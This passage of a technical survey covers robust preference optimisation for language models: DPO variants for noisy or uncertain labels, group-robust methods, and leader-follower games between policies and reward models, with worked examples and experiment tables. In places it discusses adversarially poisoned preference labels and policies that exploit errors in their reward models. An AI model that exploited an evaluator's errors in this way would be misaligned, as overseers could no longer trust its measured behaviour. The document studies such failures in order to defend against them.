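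The mechanism behind early stopping is clearer, because wrong labels stand out only after the policy has learned something. Liu and colleagues trained DPO for three epochs and tracked the share of each batch's gradient energy from the top 30% of its pairs. This share was moderate at first and rose steadily, while validation accuracy stagnated or fell. In Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' film-review test, DPO on noisy labels scored 0.93 after 200 steps (about a third of an epoch), 0.72 after 400, and 0.88 from 600 onwards. Stopping at 200 steps would have closed roughly half of the gap to clean training, but rDPO had already reached 0.99.

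The developer must also choose the right checkpoint. If annotators reverse labels at random with probability η, a checkpoint with true accuracy a scores (1 − 2η)a + η on validation data with the same errors, so the ranking of checkpoints does not change. At η = 0.4, though, a true difference of 10 points shrinks to 2, which is easy to miss in a small validation set. If the errors are systematic, a checkpoint that has learned them scores higher on the validation data.

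For KLDPO, stopping early has the same drawback as using a small radius. While the losses are still nearly equal, the weights are too, so the groups the adversary is supposed to protect get almost no extra weight.

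## Adversaries on labels, prompts and annotator groups

KLDPO's adversary reweights whole preference pairs, so it can put more weight on a mislabelled one. An adversary that can only change labels keeps every pair's weight fixed and can at most make its label less certain. Other methods restrict the adversary to changing rankings, prompts or the shares of annotator groups. A narrow adversary is easier to compute, but the developer has to know in advance which part of the data is unreliable.

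### What a doubtful label adds to the loss

Let q be the probability that an annotator prefers the first of two responses, and let ξ be the policy's margin for that response. The loss is ℓ(ξ) = log(1 + e^(−ξ)) if the annotator prefers the first response and ℓ(−ξ) otherwise. Since ℓ(−ξ) = ℓ(ξ) + ξ, the expected loss is

ℓ(ξ) + (1 − q) ξ.

Moving q by up to ρ changes this by at most ρ|ξ|. The adversary lowers q if the policy favours the first response and raises it if the policy favours the second, so

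worst-case loss = expected loss + ρ|ξ|.

Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026) derived this penalty in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* and noted that it holds for any kind of policy, provided that q ± ρ stays between 0 and 1. Their ambiguity set is a W1 ball over the two possible labels. Reversing a label has a transport cost of 1 whatever the margin, but the adversary's gain grows with the margin, so the penalty depends on the policy and changes what it learns. In SGPO, the transport cost of reversing a label is 2|ξ|, which grows as fast as the gain.

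Most datasets have only one label per pair. Then q is 1, the adversary can only lower it, and the loss becomes

ℓ(ξ) + ρ · max(ξ, 0),

as Jian and Yang prove. For positive margins this equals (1 − ρ) ℓ(ξ) + ρ ℓ(−ξ), the loss of someone who believes the label with probability 1 − ρ. Treating labels this way is called label smoothing, and its preference-training version is conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell described in 2023. The two losses differ only when the policy contradicts the label. Label smoothing then weakens the pair's pull by ρ, and the robust loss leaves it as in DPO.

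The slope of the robust loss at a positive margin is ρ − σ(−ξ), which is zero at

ξ = log((1 − ρ) / ρ).

The best margin is 2.20 at ρ = 0.1 and 4.60 at ρ = 0.01. At ρ = 0.5 or more it is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the pair. DPO has no finite best margin on a pair with one label.

Whether a finite target helps depends on how closely the policy can fit individual pairs. Suppose annotators reverse 10% of the labels, and either response was equally likely to be the better one beforehand. Each label then has a 90% chance of being right, which corresponds to a margin of 2.20. A large model trained with DPO could memorise a pair and assign its label a probability near 1. But in the single-feature example, one number has to fit all the pairs, so the noise already lowers DPO's margin. Smoothing corrects for the same noise again, which is why its margin ended even further below the correct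 2.20.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show where the double counting arises. If annotators reverse labels at a rate η, the observed label has probability (1 − η) σ(ξ) + η σ(−ξ). Minimising the negative logarithm of this probability would recover 2.20 in the example. Conservative DPO averages the two logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. By Jensen's inequality, this gives an upper bound on the exact loss, but the two have their minima at different points. rDPO corrects in the other direction.

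Smoothing did worse than ordinary DPO in one direct comparison. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) tested conservative DPO on the planning dataset Plasma Plan with soft labels, which are probabilities instead of verdicts. With 10%, 20% and 30% of the labels flipped, conservative DPO won 73.4%, 71.7% and 70.6% of comparisons with the model PaLM 2-L, while DPO on flipped binary labels won 83.0%, 81.5% and 79.6%. Both methods lost about three points as the noise rose, so smoothing gave little extra protection, and conservative DPO scored nine or ten points lower at every noise level. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods were trained on different kinds of labels.

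The limit ρ applies to each pair separately, which makes the adversary weaker than if the limit applied to the whole dataset. If half the pairs have margin 2 and half have margin 0.5, an adversary limited to 0.1 per pair can raise the average loss by 0.125. An adversary free to reverse any 10% of the labels would pick only pairs with margin 2 and raise it by 0.2.

### DPO-PRO and soft scores

DPO-PRO, the method of Kim and colleagues, uses the same penalty with a different weight for each pair. They also defend doubting only the labels by arguing that developers increasingly run DPO in rounds, with new prompts and responses each time, which makes errors in either less important. This argument is weaker than it looks for responses, because more samples from the same model would not have supplied the traditional replies missing from most candidate sets in the survey of 15,000 people described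 at the beginning.

DPO-PRO needs a soft score q for each pair. The adversary may replace q by any p with

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) ≤ ρ,

which is a chi-squared ball. The expected loss is a straight line in p, so the adversary goes to the end of the interval. If the policy favours the first response, the worst case is

p = max(0, q − √(ρ q(1 − q))),

and if it favours the second, the adversary raises q by the same amount, up to 1. Unless p hits 0 or 1, the penalty is therefore √(ρ q(1 − q)) · |ξ|. It is largest for pairs near 50:50 and vanishes for unanimous ones. The table compares the best margin for a single pair under DPO, under a label adversary with a fixed limit, and under DPO-PRO.

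| Soft score q | DPO | Fixed limit, ρ = 0.1 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.39 | 1.42 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.09 | 3.14 |
| 1 (a single label) | unbounded | 2.20 | unbounded |

DPO-PRO is stricter than the fixed limit on weak preferences and more permissive on strong ones. When a pair has only one label, q(1 − q) is zero and DPO-PRO reduces to DPO. It therefore offers no protection on an ordinary dataset with one label per pair, even though a single label is the least reliable kind. For such data, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing the labels 1 and 0 with slightly softer values, which gives every pair the same penalty weight and turns the method back into a form of label smoothing.

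Computing the adversary's p takes only a few arithmetic operations, and by Danskin's theorem the training step can treat p as a constant without approximation. Obtaining q takes much more work. A developer can average several annotators' votes, convert a reward model's scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, or query a language model repeatedly. Kim and colleagues' public health experiment used ten queries for each of 9,500 pairs.

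The formula helps explain DPO-PRO's mixed results in the previous section. At ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero for every score between 0.35 and 0.65. Reversing 30% of the labels turns a score of 0.88 into 0.65, so the best margin becomes zero for nearly every preference that was weaker than 88% before the noise. This is consistent with the largest radius having the lowest win rate in that column of the UltraFeedback results. The noise also squeezes all scores into the range from 0.3 to 0.7, where √(q(1 − q)) varies only between 0.46 and 0.50. The experiment therefore hardly tests what distinguishes DPO-PRO from a fixed limit, which is that its caution varies from pair to pair.

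In the public health task the radius was also 0.1. With 30% of the labels reversed, even a unanimous score falls to 0.7, for which the best margin is 0.22 under DPO-PRO and 0.85 under DPO. So the policy that won 63.9% of comparisons had probably moved little from its starting point. Two examples fit this explanation. When asked to prioritise young and elderly mothers, the DPO policy wrote a reward function that also favoured low education and low income, while the DPO-PRO policy's function left out income. When asked for midday calls, the DPO policy gave most weight to the 10:30 to 12:30 slot, while the DPO-PRO policy used only the later slot. Kim and colleagues regard these narrower interpretations as cautious, but two chosen examples can't establish a pattern.

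### Uncertain rankings

When an annotator ranks several responses to a prompt, the adversary can change the ranking. Wu and colleagues work with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to lists. The model draws the best response with probability proportional to e^g, where g is the policy's implicit reward, then draws the next best from those that remain, and so on. With implicit rewards g_1, …, g_K in ranked order, the loss is

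Σ_i [log(e^(g_i) + … + e^(g_K)) − g_i].

The adversary may move a share ρ of the probability from the observed ranking to any others, which is a total variation ball of radius ρ. It does best by putting the whole share on the single worst ranking:

worst-case loss = (1 − ρ) · loss of the observed ranking + ρ · loss of the worst ranking.

A list of four responses has 24 rankings and a list of ten has 3.6 million, but sorting the responses is enough to find the worst one. The rewards g_i that the loss subtracts have the same total in every order, so rankings differ only in the sums inside the logarithms, which run over the responses still to be ranked. Ranking the lowest-scoring remaining response first keeps those sums as large as possible, so the worst ranking lists the responses from the lowest implicit reward to the highest. For rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72 for the order that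 matches them and 3.72 for its reverse. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss of the matching order is 0.9 · 0.72 + 0.1 · 3.72 = 1.02. For two responses, the robust loss reduces to the single-label formula ℓ(ξ) + ρ · max(ξ, 0).

Total variation does not account for how different two rankings are, so the adversary can reverse a whole list as easily as it can swap two nearly equal responses. It always chooses the reverse of the policy's ranking, a mistake human annotators are unlikely to make.

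For log-linear policies, the robust objective is convex, and Wu and colleagues prove that its gap to the optimum after T training steps is at most of order 1/√T. This is the standard rate for convex objectives with kinks, which occur here where two implicit rewards tie. The theorem covers how quickly training solves the robust problem but doesn't address how well the resulting policy serves users.

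The experiments used UltraFeedback, which has four responses per prompt, with a share of the training rankings corrupted in one of two ways. Near-tie noise swaps the two adjacent responses with the closest scores, and top-rank noise moves a lower-ranked response to first place. The table gives Kendall's τ for Qwen3-8B on clean test rankings. Kendall's τ is the share of response pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 0.3 means 65% are right.

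| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Listwise, no adversary | Listwise, ρ = 0.05 | Listwise, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% near-tie noise | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.348 | 0.356 | 0.333 |
| 100% near-tie noise | 0.281 | 0.310 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| 40% top-rank noise | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| 100% top-rank noise | 0.039 | −0.016 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

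Most of the advantage over DPO comes from using the whole list. The listwise loss without an adversary beats DPO by 0.019 to 0.064. Adding an adversary with ρ = 0.05 loses 0.015 on clean data, gains less than 0.01 in three of the noisy settings, and gains 0.043 when every training ranking has the wrong response on top. With ρ = 0.10, the robust method does worse than the listwise loss without an adversary in all five settings. The larger radius doesn't help even under the heaviest noise, where it should help most, so the gain at 0.05 needs repeated runs before anyone relies on it. The pattern is similar on the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, where the gain under the heaviest noise is 0.035 at ρ = 0.05 and almost zero at 0.10.

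DPO collapses in the last row because it trains on one chosen response and one rejected one, and here the chosen response was never the best. If the promoted response is equally likely to be any of the three lower ones, the corrupted list still orders four of its six pairs correctly on average.

### Groups of annotators

Suppose 80% of the preference pairs come from people who prefer the first kind of response 90% of the time, and 20% from people who prefer the second kind 90% of the time. The first kind wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of comparisons. The earlier example, in which a fifth of the labels were wrong, gave the same win rate. Here every label is right, but telling the two cases apart requires a record of who made each comparison.

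Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, were the first to build such a record into DPO. Their objective is the loss of the worst-off group,

min over policies of max over groups g of (average DPO loss on the pairs of group g).

The adversary controls a weight for each group and cannot touch the pairs inside it. (The abbreviation GRPO also belongs to an unrelated reinforcement learning method, so the name of the DPO version, GR-DPO, is safer.)

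In the example, DPO's margin of 1.05 gives the majority an average loss of 0.41 and the minority 1.24. The policy with the lowest worst-group loss has a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69 for both groups, so it learns nothing from a dataset in which everyone has clear preferences. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group to the prompt, as a description or an index. The policy can then answer each group differently, with margins of 2.20 and −2.20 and a loss of 0.33 for both. Plain DPO on the same prompts would also find this policy if the model could fit each group separately. The group weights therefore matter when the model lacks the capacity or training time to fit every group well. The policy also needs the user's group as an input after deployment.

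GR-DPO solves the problem by alternating between weights and policy:

1. Draw a group in proportion to its number of pairs, and draw one pair from it.
2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(s · (N/N_g) · loss), where s is a step size, N_g the number of pairs in the group and N the total, and rescale all weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Take a DPO step on the pair, multiplied by the group's new weight and by N/N_g.

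The factor N/N_g corrects for small groups being drawn less often. With equal starting weights and s = 0.1, the minority would have about 70% of the weight after ten steps if the losses in the example stayed at 0.41 and 1.24. Because the weights depend on a group's accumulated loss, a single mislabelled pair has much less influence than under KLDPO. However, a group whose labels are noisy throughout still gains weight.

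Unlike the SGPO game on an unbounded line, this game has a Nash equilibrium for log-linear policies, because the group weights form a closed and bounded set. The worst-group loss of the average policy over T steps is within order 1/√T of the lowest possible.

Ramesh and colleagues first simulated two groups with 300 preference pairs and 20 random seeds. They compared the robust method with DPO and with importance sampling, which weights each pair by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, importance sampling performed nearly as well as the robust method. When one group was harder to learn, importance sampling was not enough because it corrects only for size. They acknowledge that the robust method has no significant advantage when the groups are balanced and equally difficult.

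They then fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. This test used IPO, a variant of DPO that pulls the margin towards a fixed target with a squared loss. Over five seeds, the robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than IPO, and it put more weight on the two countries that the model fitted worst before preference training. In each pair, the preferred answer was the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was picked at random from the others. This removed disagreement within countries before training, so an answer chosen by a narrow plurality counted as much as a near-unanimous one.

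*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) compares each named group's welfare with the best that any fixed lottery over responses could give that group. This is closer to regret than to worst-case loss, so a group that is hard to please under every policy doesn't dominate. The paper's review of related work describes a method by Latham and Moharrami that maximises the whole population's welfare subject to a minimum for protected groups. All of these methods require knowing who belongs to which group. Without that knowledge, a developer can use a method by Halpern and colleagues, which learns a collection of reward functions that split over each pair of responses in the same proportion as the annotators did.

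### Three adversaries at once

TPO, by Jian and Yang, combines the adversaries on labels, prompts and groups, each with its own radius. The responses stay fixed, because the dataset already contains them. The ambiguity set is rectangular, meaning that a choice at one level does not use up the budget at another. The adversary can therefore solve its problem from the inside out:

- For each pair, it doubts the label, which adds ρ · max(ξ, 0) to the loss.
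- For each prompt, it shifts the embedding in the direction that raises this new loss, at a cost proportional to the squared length of the shift.
- Across groups, it moves weight towards those with the highest resulting loss, within a total variation ball around the training shares.

In principle, a developer can give expert annotators a smaller label radius than crowdworkers, which no single ball around the whole dataset allows.

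The algorithm follows the same order at every training step, then updates the policy. For the prompts, it starts from a shift of zero and takes one step of 0.001 times the gradient, shortening the shift if it exceeds the radius. It also feeds the shifted prompt to the reference policy, so that the margin compares the two policies on the same input. The penalty on a shift has zero slope at zero, so its multiplier does not affect this single step, and the radius matters only if it is smaller than the step. This would explain why, in Jian and Yang's sensitivity analysis, performance rises with the prompt radius and then quickly levels off.

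They tested TPO on the same kind of emotion texts as Xu and colleagues, with labels from a reward that is 80% fear and 20% anger. For the test data, they changed the mix of groups, replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, reversed the reward to 80% anger, or did all three. The table shows how many percentage points TPO gains over DPO in preference accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the policy favours the right response.

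| Model | No shift | Groups | Prompts | Preferences | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.2 |

On the Qwen models, the gain is much larger under shift than without it, as expected from a robust method. On the Llama models, the gain is about as large without shift, which suggests that the method acts as a general regulariser.

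When used alone, the adversary designed for a given shift was not always the most effective against it. On Qwen2.5-0.5B with a changed mix of groups, worst-group accuracy was 76.2% for DPO, 76.8% with only the group adversary, and 80.4% with only the prompt adversary. The prompt adversary was also the most effective single adversary when preferences changed.

The group adversary was unlikely to help much in this test, because the largest group radius that Jian and Yang tried was 0.2 and the total variation distance between the training and test shares was 0.32. The training shares were 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%, and the test shares were equal. The emotion data has no annotator information, so the groups were clusters of prompt and response embeddings, not groups of people. The preference shift, from a fear reward to an anger reward, was also milder than it sounds. DPO's accuracy on the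 smaller Qwen model fell only from 86.9% to 82.9%, so the two rewards must agree on most of the pairs.

A separate test reversed up to 40% of the training labels and used only TPO's label adversary. With random reversals, rDPO performed best, as its assumptions predict, while TPO generally beat DPO and did about as well as Dr. DPO. When an attacker reversed the pairs with the largest reward differences, Dr. DPO did well at low reversal rates and TPO beat all the others at high rates. Jian and Yang attribute TPO's advantage to its penalty on large margins, which limits how confident the policy becomes in the reversed pairs. They chose each method's settings on clean validation labels, which a developer with poisoned data may not have.

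On OpenLLM Leaderboard v2, the differences are small. With the 1B Llama model, the average score over the six benchmarks is 28.3% for DPO, 28.0% for WDPO, 28.8% for TPO and 29.0% for Dr. DPO. TPO's clearest gain is on IFEval, which tests instruction following, where the 8B model's score rises from 75.4% to as much as 79.6%. With DPO, the 8B model solves 19.5% of the MATH problems, compared with 3% in Xu and colleagues' experiment. This supports the suspicion that their DPO runs had damaged the model and that KLDPO's large gain on MATH mostly made up for that damage.

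On two H100 GPUs, the group adversary alone added 3.5 minutes to DPO's training time for the 1B model, the group and prompt adversaries together added 13.8 minutes, and all three added 14.9 minutes. The label adversary therefore added the least time, about one minute. In the sensitivity analysis, the label radius also mattered more than the other two, and setting it too large lowered accuracy. In the emotion tests, Jian and Yang chose all the radii by average accuracy on validation data with the same groups, prompts and preferences as the training data. This keeps the shifted test sets out of the tuning but favours radii that help when there is no shift.

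## Games in which the follower is a policy or a reward model

In SGPO, Chu and colleagues made the follower a worst-case distribution of margins. Other leader-follower methods for preference training use a reward model or a second language model as the follower. Most of them take the preference labels as given and guard against other problems, such as a policy that exploits errors in its reward model.

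### Who moves first when the policy writes the data

Many developers now run RLHF repeatedly, collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses, retraining the reward model on them and training the policy further. The policy's responses therefore determine what the reward model learns next. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) studies what goes wrong when policy training ignores this dependence.

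Suppose the policy controls one number y, such as how detailed its responses are. The reference policy has y = 0, and the true value of a response is 2y − y², which peaks at y = 1. Moving away from the reference policy incurs a penalty of 0.1y². The reward model can only have the linear form φy, and each retraining sets φ so that the reward matches the true value at the policy's current y, called θ. This gives φ = 2 − θ.

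Ordinary training treats φ as fixed while it updates the policy. If the updates are small, the policy settles at θ = 1.67, where the true value of its responses is 0.56. A policy that leads the game accounts for the reward model's reaction, so it maximises (2 − θ)θ − 0.1θ² and settles at 0.91, with a true value of 0.99. The results differ because a line fitted at θ overestimates responses slightly beyond θ. Ordinary training moves the policy toward those responses, and retraining the reward model then shifts the overestimate to responses further out.

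When the reward model leads, it chooses φ by accounting for the policy's response, θ = 5φ. Its goal is to predict the value of the responses the policy then writes. Its predictions are perfect at φ = 0.33, which puts the policy at 1.67 again. They are also perfect at φ = 0, where the policy stays at the reference. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the policy's own responses even when those responses are poor.

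Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary training "alignment collapse". In their small neural-network experiments, collapse was particularly likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent the true utility, as in this example. A reward model that had learned 2y − y² exactly would not change with the policy's position, so the order of moves would not matter.

Researchers have tried these games with either player as the leader. In *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a policy plays against a learned model of its environment, and either can lead as long as the follower learns quickly and the leader slowly. *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning* (2022) shows that when learning from demonstrations, the order also changes the training data. When the policy leads, the reward function trains almost to convergence on data from the current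 policy alone. When the reward function leads, it changes gradually and trains on data from the current policy and all earlier versions.

In STA-RLHF (2024), Makar-Limanov, Prakash and colleagues made the policy the leader in RLHF. In PARL, published the same year by Chakraborty and colleagues, the reward model is the leader. *Bilevel reinforcement learning via the development of hyper-gradient without lower-level convexity* (2024) describes PARL's policy as optimising the current reward at the lower level, while the upper level adjusts the reward until its predicted preferences match the labels. *Reward Shaping for Inference-Time Alignment* also makes the reward designer the leader, because the KL penalty makes a policy inherit biases from its base model, and a designer who anticipates this can reshape the reward to offset them.

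In *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, Shen, Yang and Chen (2024) also make the reward model the leader and point out a connection to DPO. If each response is a single decision and the policy can choose any distribution over responses, the follower's optimal policy is given by the formula that Rafailov and colleagues inverted to express the reward in terms of the policy. Substituting this formula into the leader's loss gives the DPO loss, except that the comparisons come from the current policy instead of a fixed dataset. DPO needs no nested game because its follower has an exact solution and its data do not depend on the policy.

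### Approximating the follower's reaction

When no such formula exists, the leader needs the derivative of its objective through the follower's response. Let J(θ, φ) be the policy's objective, L(θ, φ) the reward model's loss, and φ(θ) the reward model that retraining produces. The gradient for a policy that leads is

∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · φ′(θ), with φ′(θ) = −(∂²L/∂φ²)^(−1) · ∂²L/∂φ∂θ.

Ordinary training uses only ∂J/∂θ. Gauthier and colleagues call the rest of the gradient the steering term, because it measures how the policy steers the reward model. At θ = 1.67 in the example, ∂J/∂θ is zero and the steering term is −1.67, so the policy should move back to a smaller θ. According to Gauthier and colleagues, STA-RLHF used a heuristic nested gradient and did not work out this term.

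The main obstacle is inverting ∂²L/∂φ², a matrix with as many rows and columns as the reward model has parameters. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, by Prakash, He and colleagues, uses the Nyström method, which replaces a large matrix with a simpler one built from a few of its columns. The paper shares some authors with STA-RLHF, but it studies actor-critic reinforcement learning rather than RLHF. In actor-critic learning, a second model estimates how good the policy's actions are.

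With the policy as follower, the formula may not apply at all. It assumes that the follower's loss is strongly convex, so that there is exactly one best response, but a policy's expected return is not convex in its parameters. Shen and colleagues avoid the derivative by adding a penalty to the leader's loss:

leader's loss + λ · (highest return possible under the current reward − the policy's return).

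This needs only first derivatives, but keeping the policy's shortfall below about δ requires a λ of order 1/δ, and the algorithm still has to solve the reinforcement learning problem approximately for each new reward. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (2024) estimates the leader's gradient in a way that works with any learning algorithm the follower uses. If the leader can also control the follower's training, the follower needs on the order of log(1/δ) iterations to reach accuracy δ, instead of 1/δ². The paper's experiments cover incentives and tax design, not language models.

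Gauthier and colleagues keep the steering term but simplify it drastically. They replace the matrix by the identity and treat each response separately, which turns the term into a correction to the response's reward r:

−(r − U) · ‖∇_φ r‖²,

where U is the response's true value. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. In the example, this correction at full weight moves the policy to 0.95, close to the 0.91 of the exact solution. Since U is unknown in practice, a second version uses the change in a response's reward between two successive reward models. If retraining has just lowered the reward, the old one was probably too high.

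Both versions were tested on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 rounds. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and trained on the one with the highest corrected reward, while another 1B model supplied the preference labels. A judge model then compared answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. With ties excluded, the version with access to the labelling model's preferences won 63.2% of comparisons with ordinary training, and the version that uses successive reward models won 54.6%.

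The 63.2% overstates the advantage, because the baseline had to select its responses without access to those preferences. The 54.6% comes from 242 wins and 201 losses, excluding 374 ties. Gauthier and colleagues report p = 0.029 for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06. This is weak evidence that a developer without an oracle would benefit.

### A follower that improves the answer

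Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (SLHF), drop the reward model and let two policies play. The leader writes a response y to a prompt. The follower sees the prompt and y, and writes a response y′ of its own. A preference function p(y beats y′), either a model trained on comparisons or a language model acting as judge, scores the pair. The leader maximises, and the follower minimises, the average of

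p(y beats y′) − τ_L · KL(leader ‖ its reference) + τ_F · KL(follower ‖ its reference).

With positive τ_L and τ_F and a reference policy that gives every response some probability, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

Unlike a reward model, a preference function can represent cyclic preferences. Suppose 40% of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, 35% in the order B, C, A, and 25% in the order C, A, B. Then A beats B in 65% of comparisons, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%, even though each annotator's ranking is consistent.

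RLHF fits Bradley-Terry rewards, which rank the responses, and the top response depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. If the dataset compares each pair equally often, B gets the highest reward because it wins 55% of its comparisons. If the dataset has no comparisons between A and C, A gets the highest reward, and if it has none between B and C, C does. Without a KL penalty, the policy always gives the response with the highest reward.

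Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. Here that policy answers A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. In SLHF, the follower's best reply to A is C, to B is A, and to C is B. Against these replies, the leader would win 40%, 35% and 25% of comparisons, respectively, so it always answers A.

The table gives each policy's win rate against the strongest possible rival, depending on what the rival knows.

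| Policy | Rival knows the probabilities only | Rival sees the response |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF on balanced data (always B) | 35% | 35% |
| Nash learning (A 50%, B 20%, C 30%) | 50% | 34.5% |
| SLHF leader (always A) | 40% | 40% |

A policy that moves first is at a disadvantage when the follower sees the response it drew. If the follower sees only the probabilities of the leader's responses, the minimax theorem implies that the leader can do as well as in simultaneous play, which is why Nash learning reaches a 50% win rate. When the follower sees the drawn response, the leader gains nothing by randomising, and without KL penalties SLHF always has a solution in which neither player randomises.

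Pásztor and colleagues also use the follower after training. When a user dislikes a response and asks for another, the follower generates one conditioned on the previous response. In the example, the responses are A, then C, then B, so 40% of users have seen their favourite after one response, 65% after two and all of them after three. With repeated draws from the Nash policy, the shares are 35%, 55% and 69%, while the RLHF policy returns B every time.

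The StackelbergGDA algorithm updates both policies at the same time, with larger steps for the follower so that it stays close to its best response to the leader. A single language model plays both roles, acting as the follower when the prompt adds an instruction to improve the previous answer. The convergence guarantee covers the average of the policies over training but not the final policy.

They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a preference model estimated from HelpSteer2. The leader's responses beat the starting model's 73% of the time and tied with Nash learning's. The follower's responses beat the starting model's 80% of the time, Nash learning's 59% of the time and the leader's 61% of the time. They used the same preference model for training, choosing the settings and evaluation, so these figures mainly show that the algorithm optimises its objective. The follower also writes its answer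 after seeing a first one, so a fair comparison would allow the other methods two attempts.

A larger test with separate benchmarks started from the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval, raw (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 before preference training | 8.83 | 14.26 | 67.46 |
| Tulu 3 with DPO | 33.37 | 40.15 | 75.23 |
| SLHF leader | 35.04 | 25.59 | 71.71 |
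| SLHF follower | 44.57 | 34.47 | 61.92 |

SLHF beats DPO only after the correction for answer length. The DPO model trained on responses and feedback from stronger models, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the game. The follower is much worse than the leader at following precise instructions. Part of this gap comes from the prompt format, since the untrained model's IFEval score fell to 59.89% when it played the follower.

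### Searching for the evaluator's errors

A preference model sometimes prefers the response that people would reject, and a policy optimised against it will find some of these errors. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use this tendency to find comparisons that people should label. Since the human preference for a newly generated pair is unknown, they train five preference models on different prompts and use the variance of their predictions as a proxy for error.

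The leader writes a response that keeps this variance low whatever the reply is. The follower sees the response and writes the reply that makes the variance highest. Formenti and colleagues also tried a leader that does not learn, and the follower trained against it scored lower on IFEval. They think such a follower learns to exploit quirks of the leader's fixed response distribution.

Their algorithm is called Stackelberg Mirror Descent-Ascent (SMIDA). Let u be the variance, η_F the follower's step size, and τ_F the strength of its KL penalty. For every prompt x and leader's response y, the follower's new probability of a reply y′ is proportional to

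(old probability)^(1 − η_F τ_F) · (reference probability)^(η_F τ_F) · e^(η_F u(x, y, y′)).

The leader's update has the same form, but the exponent is negative and contains the follower's current average variance minus its KL penalty. The follower has a separate distribution for every response the leader might write, so its update does not depend on the leader's policy. The follower therefore converges on its own, and the variance and penalty terms in the leader's exponent converge with it.

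The convergence theorem requires finitely many prompts and responses, reference policies that give every response some probability, positive KL penalties, and

0 < η_L τ_L < η_F τ_F ≤ 1.

The bound on each player's KL divergence from the equilibrium is then multiplied by 1 − ητ at each step. With η_L τ_L = 0.05 and η_F τ_F = 0.2, the leader's bound falls to 0.6% of its initial value after 100 steps, and the follower's is nearly zero. Unlike StackelbergGDA's guarantee, this one covers the final policies. It does not extend to neural networks, where training was often unstable until Formenti and colleagues gradually raised the follower's relative learning rate.

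Disagreement within the ensemble predicts its errors moderately well. On UltraFeedback comparisons, with another language model as the oracle, the ensemble was right 92.0% of the time on the 10% of comparisons with the lowest variance and 59.4% of the time on the 10% with the highest. The next test compared the trained policies with the untrained reference policies on new prompts, and flagged a comparison if its variance would fall in the top 10% for the reference policies.

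| Share of generated comparisons (%) | Reference policies | Trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged for high disagreement | 10.0 | 33.7 |
| Ensemble reverses the oracle's preference | 34.3 | 19.4 |
| Flagged and reversed | 4.4 | 9.6 |
| Flagged and reversed, oracle's preference clear | 2.6 | 7.0 |

A preference is clear when the oracle's probability is more than 0.3 from one half. Training more than doubled the number of flagged errors per generated comparison, as intended.

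Labels usually cost more than generated text, however, so the number of errors found per label also matters. Of the trained policies' flagged comparisons, 29.7% were reversals. For the reference policies the share is about 44%, since about 10% of all comparisons were flagged and 4.4% were both flagged and reversed. Even unselected comparisons from the reference policies reverse the oracle 34.3% of the time. A developer who can afford 100 labels would therefore find more errors by generating many responses with the untrained model and labelling the flagged ones. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that the reference policies have a higher overall rate. They have not yet tested whether retraining on the errors makes the evaluator more reliable.

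### Uncertain preferences in a simultaneous game

Nash learning treats the estimated preference function as exact. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, add an adversary that can change it, and solve

max over π of min over ν and p of (win rate of π against ν under p),

with KL penalties on both policies. Here ν is the rival policy and p the preference function. The adversary may choose any p whose KL divergence from the estimate, added up over all pairs of responses, is at most ρ.

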